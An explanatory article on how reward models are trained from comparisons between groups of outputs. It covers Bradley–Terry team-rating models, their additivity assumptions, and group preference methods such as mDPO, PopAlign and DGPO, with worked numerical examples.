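# What group comparisons assume when they are used to train reward models

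## What is a group comparison, and how does it train a reward model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system for tasks where people can recognise a good output but cannot write down a formula for one. A reward model scores the system's outputs, and training adjusts the system to raise those scores. Developers usually fit the reward model to preference data made up of thousands of judgments on pairs. For each judgment, a person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one.

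Sometimes the judge compares two groups instead, such as two sets of responses or two clips of a robot moving. In a group comparison, the judge picks one group without rating the individual things, or items, in either. A reward model that needs a score for every item then has to estimate those scores from results for whole groups, much as a statistician rates individual football players from match results.

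### Scores from pairwise judgments

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo and a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Every option has a score r, and the log-odds that one option beats another equal the difference of their scores. Written as a probability:

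P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

If A scores 0.8 more than B, A should win about 69% of the time, because 1 / (1 + exp(−0.8)) is about 0.69. This holds whether the scores are 0.8 and 0 or 100.8 and 100. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score leaves it unchanged, and no amount of comparison data can determine that constant.

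*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of conditions under which the formula describes human annotators. Each response has a single fixed score. Each annotator adds a private leaning for or against each response to its score, then picks the response with the higher total. If the difference between the two leanings follows a standard logistic distribution and is drawn anew for each comparison, the annotators' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula. If the difference is Gaussian, they follow the similar Thurstone model. The standard logistic distribution has a standard deviation of about 1.8, so a score gap of 0.8 is modest compared with the disagreement among annotators, and the lower-scoring response still wins 31% of the time.

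To build the scorer, developers usually take a language model and add a small layer that turns its final internal state into one number. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) derives the training loss from maximum likelihood, the principle of choosing the scores that make the observed choices most probable. For one comparison, the loss is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

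With the gap of 0.8, the loss is 0.37 when A wins and 1.17 when B does. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average loss over the dataset.

Reward-modelling datasets have few comparisons per item by the standards of the sports leagues to which statisticians have long applied the model. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with a public chatbot arena that ranked 130 language models from more than 1.7 million votes, an average of over 26,000 matches per model. In a typical reward-modelling dataset, each response is compared only once, with one other response. N responses therefore yield N/2 comparisons, but estimating a separate score for each response from random pairings takes at least on the order of N log N. A reward model can work with fewer because it computes each score from the text, so training on one comparison also changes the scores of similar responses. Group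 comparisons rely on this too. The same function scores every item in every group, so an item's score can reflect comparisons from groups that did not include it.

### From the reward to the trained system

The system being trained is called the policy, written π, and it assigns a probability π(y|x) to each possible response y to a prompt x. Developers train it to maximise the average reward minus a penalty, which is a weight β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from a reference model, π_ref, usually the same system before this stage of training. The KL divergence is the average of log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] over the policy's own responses. Developers include the penalty because the reward model only approximates the judges' preferences, and a policy far from the reference may produce responses that score well but that no judge would like.

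Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. As Lambert shows, the best policy under the penalised objective makes π(y|x) proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + a term that depends only on the prompt

The prompt term cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula compares two responses to the same prompt. Developers can therefore use the log-ratio in the loss, train the policy on preference data, and calculate an implicit reward from the policy's own probabilities. With β at 0.5, for example, a reward gap of 0.8 between responses A and B means that training has multiplied the odds of A relative to B by about five. The prompt term also cancels when the formula compares the summed rewards of two equal-sized groups that answer the same prompts, so DPO-style methods extend easily to groups.

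### Four kinds of group comparison

The same Bradley–Terry formula applies when the options are whole groups, G and H. The model assigns each group a single number, its group score R, and P(G beats H) = σ(R(G) − R(H)). How the model computes R depends on the kind of group.

The classic group comparison is between stretches of trajectory, the record of what an agent observed and did at each step. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second clips from Atari games and simulated robots and asked which clip was better. Each clip is a group, and its steps are the items. The contractors did not rate individual steps. The reward model scored each step, and the group score was the sum of those scores. The policy then trained on the step scores as if someone had supplied them directly.

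In language modelling, a group can be a set of samples for one prompt. Suppose the prompt asks for a random integer from 0 to 9. A judge has no reason to prefer 3 to 5, but ten answers that are all 3 make a worse set than ten that spread over the range. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons*, built about 3,000 pairs of groups for a task of this type, where the preferred group was evenly spread and the rejected group was skewed. Evenness is an interaction, meaning the part of a group's value that comes from which items are together rather than from any single item.

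Bundles of products raise the same issue. *RecoAtlas* (Aouali, Vasile and colleagues, 2026), a test bed for AI shopping assistants, gives the example of a customer who wants to become a guitarist. That customer needs a guitar, a tuner, picks, a strap, a case and strings, not several fine guitars. The reward model takes the request and the whole set as input and returns one score, and it is trained with the same log-sigmoid loss as above. No person ranked the bundles. The winning sets are three to seven products that one shopper bought or rated highly within seven days, and a language model screened them for coherence. The losing examples are corrupted versions of those sets, or intact sets paired with the wrong request. The reward model therefore learns to distinguish real baskets from artificial ones, and its scores may or may not match what a shopper would choose when shown two plausible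 baskets.

Matched sets are two groups built to correspond item by item, such as two models' answers to the same prompts. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) collected answers from two language models in the same family, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 1.5 billion, and labelled the larger model's answer as the winner on every prompt. This applied one judgment about the models to every pair of answers, although the smaller model sometimes answers better. An arena does the reverse, using people's votes on individual answers to calculate scores for models.

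The shortcut has worked well enough for others to adopt it. Geng and colleagues applied it to an 8-billion-parameter model and matched the average benchmark performance of Tülu 3, an open model whose developers had used far stronger models to write the responses and GPT-4o to grade them. The grading cost about $10,000. Lambert reports that the preference data for two later open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, pair a 32-billion-parameter model's answers with those of a 0.6-billion-parameter one. In a more controlled test, Geng and colleagues trained a model to prefer its own answers to those of a smaller sibling, which raised its average score from 63.9 to 64.3. Training with the labels reversed lowered it from 63.9 to 63.2, so the direction of the model-level label is informative. These results are about the trained policy, though, which can improve on average even when the implied preference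 is wrong on many individual prompts.

### What one verdict does to the items

Under the simplest rule, a group's score is the sum of its items' scores. The reward model scores every item, and the difference between the two group scores gives p, the predicted probability of the judge's result. The loss is −log p. Its derivative is the same for every item in a group, so training pushes each score in the winning group up by an amount proportional to 1 − p and each score in the losing group down by the same amount.

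Suppose the items in the winning group score 1.0, 0.2 and −0.4, and those in the losing group sum to zero. The gap is again 0.8, and p is 0.69. All three winners receive the same push of 0.31, including the weak item. (In a neural network the items share weights, so the changes in score will differ somewhat from these pushes.) This comparison alone can't distinguish the item that made the group win from the weak item that was grouped with it. That takes further comparisons in which the weak item appears in other groups and those groups lose.

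A reward model that takes the whole group as input, as in RecoAtlas, avoids the problem by not scoring items individually. It can represent interactions, such as how much a strap is worth to someone who is also buying a guitar, but it doesn't directly estimate how much the strap itself was worth.

### Why people collect them

Some qualities are visible only in a set of outputs. An image generator asked for "a software engineer" can return a faultless picture of a man every time, and comparing any two of the pictures will not reveal the pattern. Wang and colleagues give this example and another about ideas for urban transport, where five proposals can each be sensible but all be variations on traffic technology. *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport* (Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that preferences between single samples do not imply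 alignment of the whole distribution.

The other reason to compare groups is to save human effort, since one judgment can cover many items. Christiano and colleagues found that people compared short clips nearly as fast as single states, taking three to five seconds for an average query, and that the clip comparisons were significantly more helpful for training. Feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions was enough. A second or two of gameplay usually contains something to judge, which a single frame often lacks.

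Larger groups are not always better. A choice between two groups carries at most one bit of information however many items the groups hold, so as the groups grow, each choice has to inform more unknown scores. Earlier researchers had asked people to compare entire trajectories. Christiano and colleagues asked them to compare short clips instead, and gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times the human time.

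### Groups of items and groups of people

Much of the recent literature on "groups" in preference learning concerns groups of annotators or users, which is a different problem from comparing groups of responses. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) studies users who belong to overlapping groups, each of whom compares two single responses. It is uncertain whose taste a vote reflects, and the aim is a policy that serves every group of users well. In the paper's simplest example, half the users value only response A and half value only response B. Any fixed mixture of the two responses yields an average value of one half, while a policy that is given each user's type can reach one.

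Averaging over people can hide errors. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, imagine two equally large groups of people who choose an option with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and a model that predicts 0.2 and 0.8 instead. The model matches the overall 50–50 split but is wrong about both groups. Adding up items can hide errors in a similar way, but the remedies differ. Knowing who voted helps with a divided population, but it doesn't show which of five responses won the comparison. A dataset can have both problems when people with divided tastes judge sets of responses.

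"Group" has another common use. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, the group is a batch of responses to one prompt. Each response already has its own reward, and the algorithm rescales that reward against the rest of the batch, without comparing one batch with another. In *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026) replace that batch with the reward history of a group of users who share preferences, so their method involves both senses of the word.

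### Three assumptions

Inferring item scores from group results requires three assumptions. Additivity means that a group's score is the sum or average of its items' scores, so a strap adds as much to a bundle without a guitar as to a bundle with one. Independence means that errors are unrelated across items and comparisons, and that grouping is unrelated to unmeasured causes of winning, such as an advertising campaign for some of the bundles. Identifiability means that only one set of item scores fits unlimited data, apart from stated changes such as adding the same constant to every score. It fails if the guitar and the strap only ever appear together, because raising one score and lowering the other by the same amount leaves every prediction unchanged.

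## How do team-rating models score a group?

Statisticians who rate individual players from team results have to assume a rule for combining the players' ratings into a group score. The rules in use differ in how far one very good player can make up for a bad one.

### Adding strengths

The Bradley–Terry formula has an equivalent form in which each player has a positive strength p, equal to exp(r), and A beats B with probability p(A) / [p(A) + p(B)]. A player of strength 3 beats a player of strength 1 three times in four. Huang, Lin and Weng (2004), in *A Generalized Bradley-Terry Model*, extended the formula to teams by adding up the members' strengths:

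P(A beats B) = Σp(A) / [Σp(A) + Σp(B)]

Here Σp(A) is the total strength of team A. Huang, Weng and Lin (2006) give a fuller account of the model in *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models and Multi-class Probability Estimates*, where they justify the sum by assuming that every member is equally important in the game.

Their main application was classification rather than sport. They wanted to combine classifiers that each choose between two sets of labels, for instance "3 or 8" against "1 or 7" for a handwritten digit. The labels are the players, and a label's strength is its probability of being correct. Since a digit has only one correct label, the probability that it is a 3 or an 8 is the sum of the two separate probabilities. Adding strengths therefore follows from the rules of probability when the players are labels, but it is an assumption when they are members of a team.

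Adding teammates' strengths amounts to treating a match as a race won by the team whose player arrives first. Caron and Doucet (2010), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference for Generalized Bradley-Terry Models*, describe a two-player version in which each player's arrival time is drawn from an exponential distribution whose rate is the player's strength. Each player's chance of arriving first is then their Bradley–Terry probability of winning. The earliest of several independent exponential times is also exponential, with a rate equal to the sum of the separate rates, so the strength-sum formula gives the probability that the first player to arrive from either team belongs to team A. Teammates who arrive later don't affect the result.

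### Adding abilities

Huang, Lin and Weng (2008), in *Ranking Individuals by Group Comparisons*, proposed a second model that adds the players' numbers on the log scale. Each player has an ability v, which can be negative, and T(A) is the sum of the abilities in team A. Then

P(A beats B) = exp(T(A)) / [exp(T(A)) + exp(T(B))] = σ(T(A) − T(B))

Christiano and colleagues used the same rule to score clips, with steps in place of players. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers, so this model in effect multiplies strengths, while the 2004 model adds them.

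The formula follows from an assumption about luck. Team A's performance on the day, Y(A), varies randomly around T(A), and the team with the higher performance wins. Huang and colleagues give the performance an extreme-value distribution, whose most likely value is T(A):

P(Y(A) ≤ y) = exp(−exp(−(y − T(A))))

Let X(A) = exp(−(Y(A) − T(A))), and define X(B) in the same way. X(A) exceeds any positive x with probability exp(−x), so it is an exponential variable with rate 1. Team A wins when Y(A) > Y(B), which rearranges to X(A) < X(B) · exp(D), where D = T(A) − T(B). If the two teams' luck is independent and X(B) equals x, team A wins with probability 1 − exp(−x · exp(D)). Averaging this over X(B) gives 1 − 1/(1 + exp(D)), which is σ(D).

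Huang and colleagues chose this distribution because it leads to a simple formula, and they note that others, such as the Gaussian, are possible but harder to work with. The same extreme-value noise also produces the strength-sum model if each player's performance varies separately around v and the team's performance is that of whichever member does best on the day.

In *The Player Kernel*, Maystre, Kristof and colleagues (2016) point out that the ability-sum model is a form of logistic regression. Each match becomes a row of numbers, with 1 for every player in the first team, −1 for every player in the second and 0 for everyone absent. Multiplying each entry by the player's ability and adding the products gives the log-odds that the first team wins. The rows for all the matches form the comparison matrix.

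### Adding performances

Microsoft's rating system for its Xbox Live gaming service puts the luck in the individual players. As Herbrich, Minka and Graepel explain in *TrueSkill*, each player has a skill s, and the player's performance in a given game follows a Gaussian distribution with mean s and standard deviation β. A team's performance is the sum of its members' performances. If the skills are known and draws are impossible,

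P(A beats B) = Φ([Σs(A) − Σs(B)] / [β √(n(A) + n(B))])

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and n is the number of players in a team. Xbox Live starts new players at 25 and sets β to about 4.2, so a pair whose skills total five points more than their opponents' should win about 73% of the time. The number of players appears in the denominator because each of them adds noise. Otherwise the structure is that of the ability-sum model, with a Gaussian curve in place of the logistic one.

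### Stars and weak members

With one player on each side, adding strengths and adding abilities give identical predictions. A player of ability 2 has strength exp(2), or 7.39, and beats a player of ability 0 and strength 1 in 88% of games under either model. With teams, the predictions can differ. Suppose players with abilities 2 and −2 face two players with ability 0. Both teams have a total ability of zero, so the ability-sum model gives each a 50% chance, as does TrueSkill if these are the players' skills. But the first team's strengths, 7.39 and 0.14, total 7.52, while the second team's total 2, so the strength-sum model gives the first team a 79% chance.

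The strength-sum model also fits the general form P = σ(R(A) − R(B)), with the group score R = log[exp(v₁) + exp(v₂) + …]. This function behaves like a smooth maximum, so when one member is much stronger than the others, the group score is only slightly higher than that member's ability.

Dehpanah, Ghori and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Team Skill Aggregation in Online Competitive Games*, also tried the hard maximum, which uses the best player's rating as the team's rating, and the minimum, which uses the worst player's. The table applies each rule to the example and shows the chance of beating two players of ability 0, using the logistic function throughout.

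| Group score | Abilities 2 and −2 | Weak member improves to −1 | Star declines to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of abilities | 50% | 73% | 27% |
| Average of abilities | 50% | 62% | 38% |
| Log of summed strengths | 79% | 80% | 59% |
| Highest ability | 88% | 88% | 73% |
| Lowest ability | 12% | 27% | 12% |

Improving any player's ability by one point raises the team's score by the same amount under the ability-sum rule, but the strength-sum rule raises the score very little if that player is weak.

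The rules also divide the credit for a win differently, which matters more for a reward model than the difference in their predictions. Adding abilities raises every winner's rating by the same amount, but adding strengths divides the change in proportion to strength, so the star of the uneven team gets 98% of the increase after a win and 98% of the decrease after a loss. A reward model trained by adding strengths would hardly raise the score of a poor response that happened to be in a winning set. But it would give most of the increase to whichever response it already scored highest, and early in training that response may be ahead by accident. TrueSkill instead divides the change according to how uncertain each rating is, so a newcomer's rating moves further than that of a teammate with hundreds of recorded games, whichever of them is better.

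The rule that fits real teams seems to depend on the game. Dehpanah and colleagues compared the sum, maximum and minimum on more than 100,000 matches from three online games, and the maximum predicted best in most of their tests. The largest gap was among the best players of League of Legends, a game for teams of five, where the maximum was right 76–78% of the time and the sum 59–61%. They chose those players by their latest ratings but tested the predictions on each player's first ten matches, so hindsight may explain part of the gap. Across all League of Legends players, every rule was right about half the time. In Counter-Strike, a shooter, the sum and the maximum did about equally well across all players, and both did better than the minimum.

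In its own tests on four-against-four matches of the shooter Halo 2, TrueSkill put the teams in the wrong order 35.2% of the time, compared with 34.9% for a simple adaptation of the Elo chess ratings. It was also worse than Elo at identifying even matches. Herbrich and colleagues suggest that the assumption that players' skills add up to the team's skill may have failed there because most of the games were capture-the-flag.

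In other data, the choice of model makes little difference. In *On rankings in multiplayer games*, Coyette, Modera and colleagues (2026) fitted both Bradley–Terry team models to 300 of their own lunchtime games of whist, a card game that they play two against two or one against three. The two sets of ratings had a correlation above 0.9, although the player whom the ability-sum model ranked second came fifth when strengths were added. Each set also had a correlation above 0.9 with the players' plain win rates, so these games could not have done much to distinguish the models.

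### Unequal teams, averages and weights

In whist games with one player against three, the models also differ in how an extra teammate affects a team's score. Strengths are always positive, so under the strength-sum rule any extra teammate raises the score, however weak. Abilities can be negative, so under the ability-sum rule an extra teammate can lower it.

The ability-sum rule therefore needs a meaningful zero, which the ordinary Bradley–Terry model does not have. Suppose one player faces two, and all three have ability 0. The ability-sum model gives the single player a 50% chance of winning. If we add 1 to everybody's ability, the totals become 1 and 2, and the chance falls to 27%. The strength-sum model gives 33% in both cases, because the change multiplies every strength by the same factor. Coyette and colleagues list this as an advantage of adding strengths. The ability-sum model doesn't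 have this problem when the teams are the same size, because the added constant cancels.

Averaging the abilities is another way to remove it. Adding a constant to every player's ability raises both averages equally, so the single player's chance stays at 50%. Team size has no value of its own, so a new member helps only if they are better than the current average. When all teams have the same number of players, the average is just the sum divided by a fixed number, so fitting either rule without a penalty gives the same predictions and ranking, with abilities on a different scale. Menke and Martinez (2007) designed a system for uneven teams in an online shooter, described in *A Bradley–Terry artificial neural network model for individual ratings in group competitions*. Dehpanah and colleagues list it among the systems that average abilities.

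Some positions matter more than others, and the strength-sum model can allow for this by multiplying each strength by a weight before adding. Huang and colleagues (2006) give the example of basketball, where many people think guards matter more than centres and forwards. The analyst has to supply these weights, because the model does not estimate them from the results.

### Fitting the models

An analyst can fit either Bradley–Terry model by maximum likelihood. Fitting is easier when the loss is convex, meaning that its value midway between two points is never above the average of its values at those points. An algorithm minimizing a convex loss can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one.

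The ability-sum loss is convex. For each result it is log[1 + exp(−D)], where D is the winner's total minus the loser's, and a convex function of a sum of abilities is convex in the abilities. The strength-sum loss may not be convex. Suppose a pair of players beats two opponents of ability 0. The loss is 0.24 if the winners have abilities of 2 and −2, or −2 and 2, but 0.69 at the midpoint, where both have ability 0. The win is evidence that at least one of the pair is strong, and the model fits it better when either player is rated above the other than when both are rated 0. Under the ability-sum rule, all three assignments have a loss of 0.69 because each pair of abilities adds up to zero.

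Huang and colleagues could guarantee a unique best fit for the strength-sum model in two cases, given enough results linking the players. One is the ordinary model with a single player on each side. The other is a dataset in which every contest involves every player, as when a classifier separates one label from all the rest. Their fitting algorithm takes the players in turn and multiplies each strength by

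[sum of 1/(team's strength) over the player's wins] / [sum of 1/(both teams' strength) over all the player's contests]

In a single contest between two pairs, with all four strengths equal, the multiplier for the first winner is (1/2) / (1/4), or 2. A loser's multiplier is zero, which sets its strength to zero, and further multiplication can't change it. Huang and colleagues therefore suggest adding a small penalty that keeps every strength positive. Each step reduces the loss, but the algorithm may stop at a point that is not the best overall fit.

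Caron and Doucet reach the same update by treating the race as missing data. The data don't record which member of the winning team finished first, so the algorithm divides each win among the members in proportion to their current strengths, recalculates the strengths and repeats. They also give a sampling version that randomly draws a first finisher for each win, which produces a range of plausible strengths for each player instead of one estimate. Coyette and colleagues found that the 2006 update needed many iterations, and they derived a faster one for each model.

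The 2008 paper gives two methods for estimating abilities in the ability-sum model. If the same teams meet repeatedly, the log of the ratio of wins to losses estimates the difference between their totals, and least squares turns those estimates into abilities. Otherwise, the analyst maximises the likelihood by adjusting one ability at a time. Both methods include a small penalty that pulls abilities towards zero. Without it, any split of the total between players who always appear together would fit the data equally well. With the penalty, the maximum-likelihood algorithm converges to the single best solution from any starting point. A neural reward model does not have this guarantee, because its loss is convex in the scores but not in the network's weights.

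TrueSkill has to update its ratings after every game, so it stores a mean and a standard deviation for each player instead of refitting the whole history. It calculates how the latest result changes these values, approximates each player's updated skill distribution with a Gaussian, and uses that as the starting point for the next game. Menke and Martinez also update ratings as results arrive. They treat the Bradley–Terry model as a one-layer neural network and correct the ratings in proportion to the error in each prediction.

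### One number per player

All of these models give each player one number that does not depend on their teammates. For the ability-sum model, Maystre and colleagues explicitly assume that each player has one independent skill and that a team's strength is the sum of its players' skills. The strength-sum rule is a little more flexible, since a good player adds less to a team's log-odds of winning if the team already has a star. Even so, replacing a player with a better one improves every team.

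Bundles of products do not always follow that pattern. Suppose two guitars should each score g and two straps should each score s. A new guitarist would rather have a guitar and a strap than two guitars. If the group score is a sum, g + s must exceed 2g, so s must be greater than g. The guitarist would also rather have a guitar and a strap than two straps, which requires g to be greater than s. No pair of numbers meets both conditions, and using an average, a sum of strengths, a maximum or a minimum instead also fails.

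## Which training methods compare sets of outputs, and what do they assume?

Since 2024, researchers have published several methods that apply the Bradley–Terry formula to sets of generated outputs. Most extend DPO, so an output's score is β times the log-ratio of its probabilities under the policy and the reference model. The methods differ in how they combine output scores into a score for the set and in how they choose the winning set.

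### From a group reward to an average

Wang and colleagues derived a group version of DPO, called multi-sample DPO or mDPO, to train on data such as their even and skewed sets of random integers. They start with a reward R(G, x) for a whole group G of responses to a prompt x, and use it as the group score in the Bradley–Terry formula. At this point R can be any function of the group, so it could reward evenness directly. Training should maximise the expected group reward minus the usual KL penalty. As in ordinary DPO, solving for the reward gives

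R(G, x) = β log[π(G|x) / π_ref(G|x)] + a term that depends only on the prompt

where π(G|x) is the probability of generating the whole group. The model generates the k responses independently, so this probability is a product:

π(G|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x) · … · π(yₖ|x)

The logarithm turns the product into a sum, which tends to be larger in magnitude for larger groups. To remove the effect of group size, Wang and colleagues replace the product with its geometric mean, the k-th root. The group score becomes an average of item scores:

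R(G, x) = (1/k) Σ β log[π(yᵢ|x) / π_ref(yᵢ|x)] + the prompt term

As in ordinary DPO, the prompt term cancels in the loss, −log σ(R(winner) − R(loser)).

Replacing π(G|x) with the product of the individual response probabilities assumes that the reward is additive. The policy generates its responses independently, but the formula for R describes the best way to generate a group, even if later responses must depend on earlier ones. Under that best policy, π(G|x) is proportional to π_ref(G|x) · exp(R(G, x)/β), which splits into a product over the responses only if R is a sum of item scores. For example, if a judge wants two coin flips to differ, the best policy makes the second flip depend on the first, which independent sampling can't do. Using the product therefore removes interactions between responses from the reward before training starts, although an averaged score may still encourage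 some kinds of diversity.

Wang and colleagues also adapted identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO that uses a squared loss to move the gap between two log-ratios towards a fixed target. Their multi-sample version, mIPO, uses the gap between the two groups' average log-ratios, so it makes the same additivity assumption.

mDPO and mIPO both treat the responses in a group as a sample from a larger distribution, so the group average is an estimate. Squaring a noisy estimate gives a result that is too large on average, and the excess equals the estimate's variance. The mIPO loss subtracts an estimate of that excess. The log-sigmoid in the mDPO loss has no such simple correction, so that loss is biased when groups are small. In a simulation, the corrected estimator had a lower error than the uncorrected one for small samples, but the two performed similarly as the samples grew.

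### Random numbers, stories and images

For the random-number task, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on their pairs of even and skewed groups. Each prompt asked for an integer from an interval that started between 0 and 1,000 and spanned 5 to 10. They added a term that raises the probability of the preferred numbers, because without it the model tended to pick numbers outside the interval. They tested the models on 100 new prompts with no limit on the interval's width, and the model with the higher-entropy output won. mDPO beat DPO on 80% of prompts, and mIPO beat IPO on 95%. But DPO and IPO, which compare single responses, beat a supervised fine-tuning baseline on 99% and 98%, so pairs of single numbers apparently provided much of the training signal.

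The story experiment used more than 8,000 fiction prompts. For each prompt, the winning set was five stories by Llama 3 8B, which was told to cover fantasy, science fiction, mystery, romance and horror. The losing set was five stories by the older Llama 2 7B, which received no genre instructions. After training Llama 3 8B on these sets, Wang and colleagues used KL divergence to measure how far its mix of genres was from uniform. Training on groups of five reduced the divergence from 0.170 to 0.142 for DPO and from 0.125 to 0.050 for IPO. GPT-4o's average quality score for the stories also rose, from 10.6 to 11.5 out of 14 with mDPO. The winning sets were more varied but also came from a newer model, so the labels mixed quality with diversity.

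For images, Wang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 80% of 50 occupations. Each winning set had six images, one for every combination of two genders and three races, and the losing set came from the original model. They measured variety on the remaining occupations with the Simpson index, the chance that two randomly chosen generated images fall in different categories. An even split would score 0.50 for gender and 0.67 for race.

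| Training | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.110 | 0.124 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the winning images | 0.318 | 0.454 |
| DPO on single images | 0.283 | 0.447 |
| mDPO on groups of six | 0.353 | 0.516 |

Most of the improvement didn't require group comparisons. Supervised fine-tuning, which doesn't use the losing images, did better than DPO and came fairly close to mDPO.

### Sets from a stronger and a weaker model

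Groups can also make automatic labels more reliable. Wang and colleagues generated five answers to each prompt with Llama 3 70B and five with Llama 3 8B, and labelled the larger model's set as the winner without judging any of the answers. Geng and colleagues later used the same shortcut with matched pairs of single answers.

The larger model is better on average but not on every answer, and averaging reduces the effect of the exceptions. If answer quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 for both models, and the larger model's mean is 0.5 higher, a single answer from the larger model is better than one from the smaller model 64% of the time. With five answers from each model, the larger model's average is better 79% of the time. In the experiment, models trained on groups beat models trained on single pairs. The win rate generally rose with group size, although mIPO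 did worse with groups of five than with groups of four.

To test whether label noise explained the gain, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o choose the winners for a fifth of the data, using groups of one, two and three. Groups had no real advantage over single pairs with these labels, but groups of two and three both did better with the original labels. The benefit of groups for ordinary instruction-following therefore seems to come from averaging out wrong labels. Training on the original labels was still worse than training on GPT-4o's, though the gap narrowed as the groups grew.

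Averaging doesn't remove differences between the models that have nothing to do with quality. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, consider stylistic features such as bullet points. If a feature appears in a fraction p of the larger model's answers and q of the smaller model's, it predicts the label on its own with accuracy

½ + ½|p − q|

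If one model uses bullet points in 70% of its answers and the other in 30%, bullet points alone identify the larger model's answer in a pair 70% of the time, with ties counted as half. Collecting more prompts doesn't reduce that accuracy. Curci and colleagues studied pairs of single answers, but larger groups should make the problem worse. With five answers from each model, comparing the number of bulleted answers would identify the larger model's set about 90% of the time, under the same rule for ties.

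In one fixed pair of models, the preferred answer was longer 82% of the time. Regularities like this seem to harm training. On average, data from fixed pairs lowered the score of a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model by 0.1 points across four benchmarks, while data from many models, labelled by a language-model judge, raised it by 4.8 points. Using nine models without a judge gave better results than the average fixed pair for three of the four models that Curci and colleagues trained, but the gains were well below those from judged data. Geng and colleagues found more encouraging results with a single pair of models.

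### Fair sets of images

Li, Singh and Grover (2024), in *PopAlign*, independently developed a similar method to reduce gender and racial bias in the image generator SDXL. SDXL showed women in only six of 100 pictures of a doctor and in none of 100 pictures of an engineer. Sampling more sets from the same prompt would rarely produce a balanced one, so they built the winning sets from prompts that specify an identity, such as "Asian male engineer", and the losing sets from the neutral prompt. A face detector and a classifier removed images that were ambiguous or didn't match their prompts. The training data covered 300 neutral prompts, and no person compared the sets.

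The derivation starts with a Bradley–Terry model for whole sets and factors each set's probability into a product over images, as in mDPO but without the geometric mean. Li and colleagues then replace the set comparison with a lower bound that is cheaper to calculate. Let dᵢ be the score of an image in the winning set, eⱼ the score of an image in the losing set, and μ any fixed baseline. For sets of equal size,

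log σ(Σdᵢ − Σeⱼ) ≥ Σ log σ(dᵢ − μ) + Σ log σ(μ − eⱼ)

The bound holds because σ(u + v) is never smaller than σ(u)σ(v). Each term on the right contains only one image, so training can process images separately. Each image takes the label of its set, and training raises its score if the set won and lowers it if the set lost. For example, the score of a picture of a male doctor rises if the picture came from the balanced set and falls if it came from the unbalanced one.

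Li and colleagues set the baseline μ to the average score in the training batch, giving winning and losing images equal weight. A baseline closer to the losing images' scores pushes those scores down harder, and training diverged when Li and colleagues tried one.

They tested the trained model on 100 new neutral prompts, with 100 images for each. They measured bias as the distance between the mix of identities that a classifier finds and an ideal mix. This distance fell from 0.417 to 0.184 for gender and from 0.666 to 0.258 for race, while standard measures of image quality stayed about the same or improved slightly. Fine-tuning on the winning images alone reduced it to 0.307 for gender and 0.471 for race, but made the images match their prompts less well. People who compared sets of five images generally found the trained model's sets fairer and similar in quality. The classifier recognises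 only two genders and six racial categories, so the results don't cover other identities.

### Groups sorted by individual rewards

In other methods, a reward model or an automatic check scores every output first, and the scores determine the groups. *Reinforcing Diffusion Models by Direct Group Preference Optimization* (2025) introduces a method of this type, DGPO, for diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. For each prompt, the current model generates a batch of images and an existing reward function scores them. The algorithm then calculates each image's advantage, as in GRPO:

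A(i) = [reward(i) − mean reward] / standard deviation of the rewards

Images with a positive advantage form the winning group and the rest form the losing group. The group score is a weighted sum of item scores, with the absolute value of the advantage as the weight:

R(G) = Σ |A(i)| · r(i)

Here r(i) is the policy's implicit reward, not the reward used to sort the images. DGPO estimates r(i) by comparing how well the policy and the reference model remove noise from the image.

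If four images have rewards of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, their advantages are 1.46, 0.37, −0.73 and −1.10, so the weights total 1.83 in both the positive and the negative group. The totals always match because advantages add up to zero. The prompt term therefore cancels even when the groups have different numbers of images, which would not happen with an unweighted sum. The difference between the two group scores is the sum of A(i) · r(i) over the whole batch. Each image's own reward determines the direction and relative size of its contribution, and the group label adds no information.

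DGPO raised the score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval, a test of whether images contain the requested objects, colours and positions, from 63% to 97%. Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO for image generators, had reached 95%, and DGPO trained nearly 30 times faster on this task and about 20 times faster overall. Accuracy at drawing requested text rose from 59% to 96%, compared with 92% for Flow-GRPO. The group loss is only one reason for the speed, because DGPO can also use a deterministic sampler, which worked better than a random one in a separate test, and doesn't train on every generation step. DGPO also did better than a version of DPO for diffusion models, but that method ignores the sizes of the rewards, so DGPO's advantage could come from using those sizes as much as from comparing groups.

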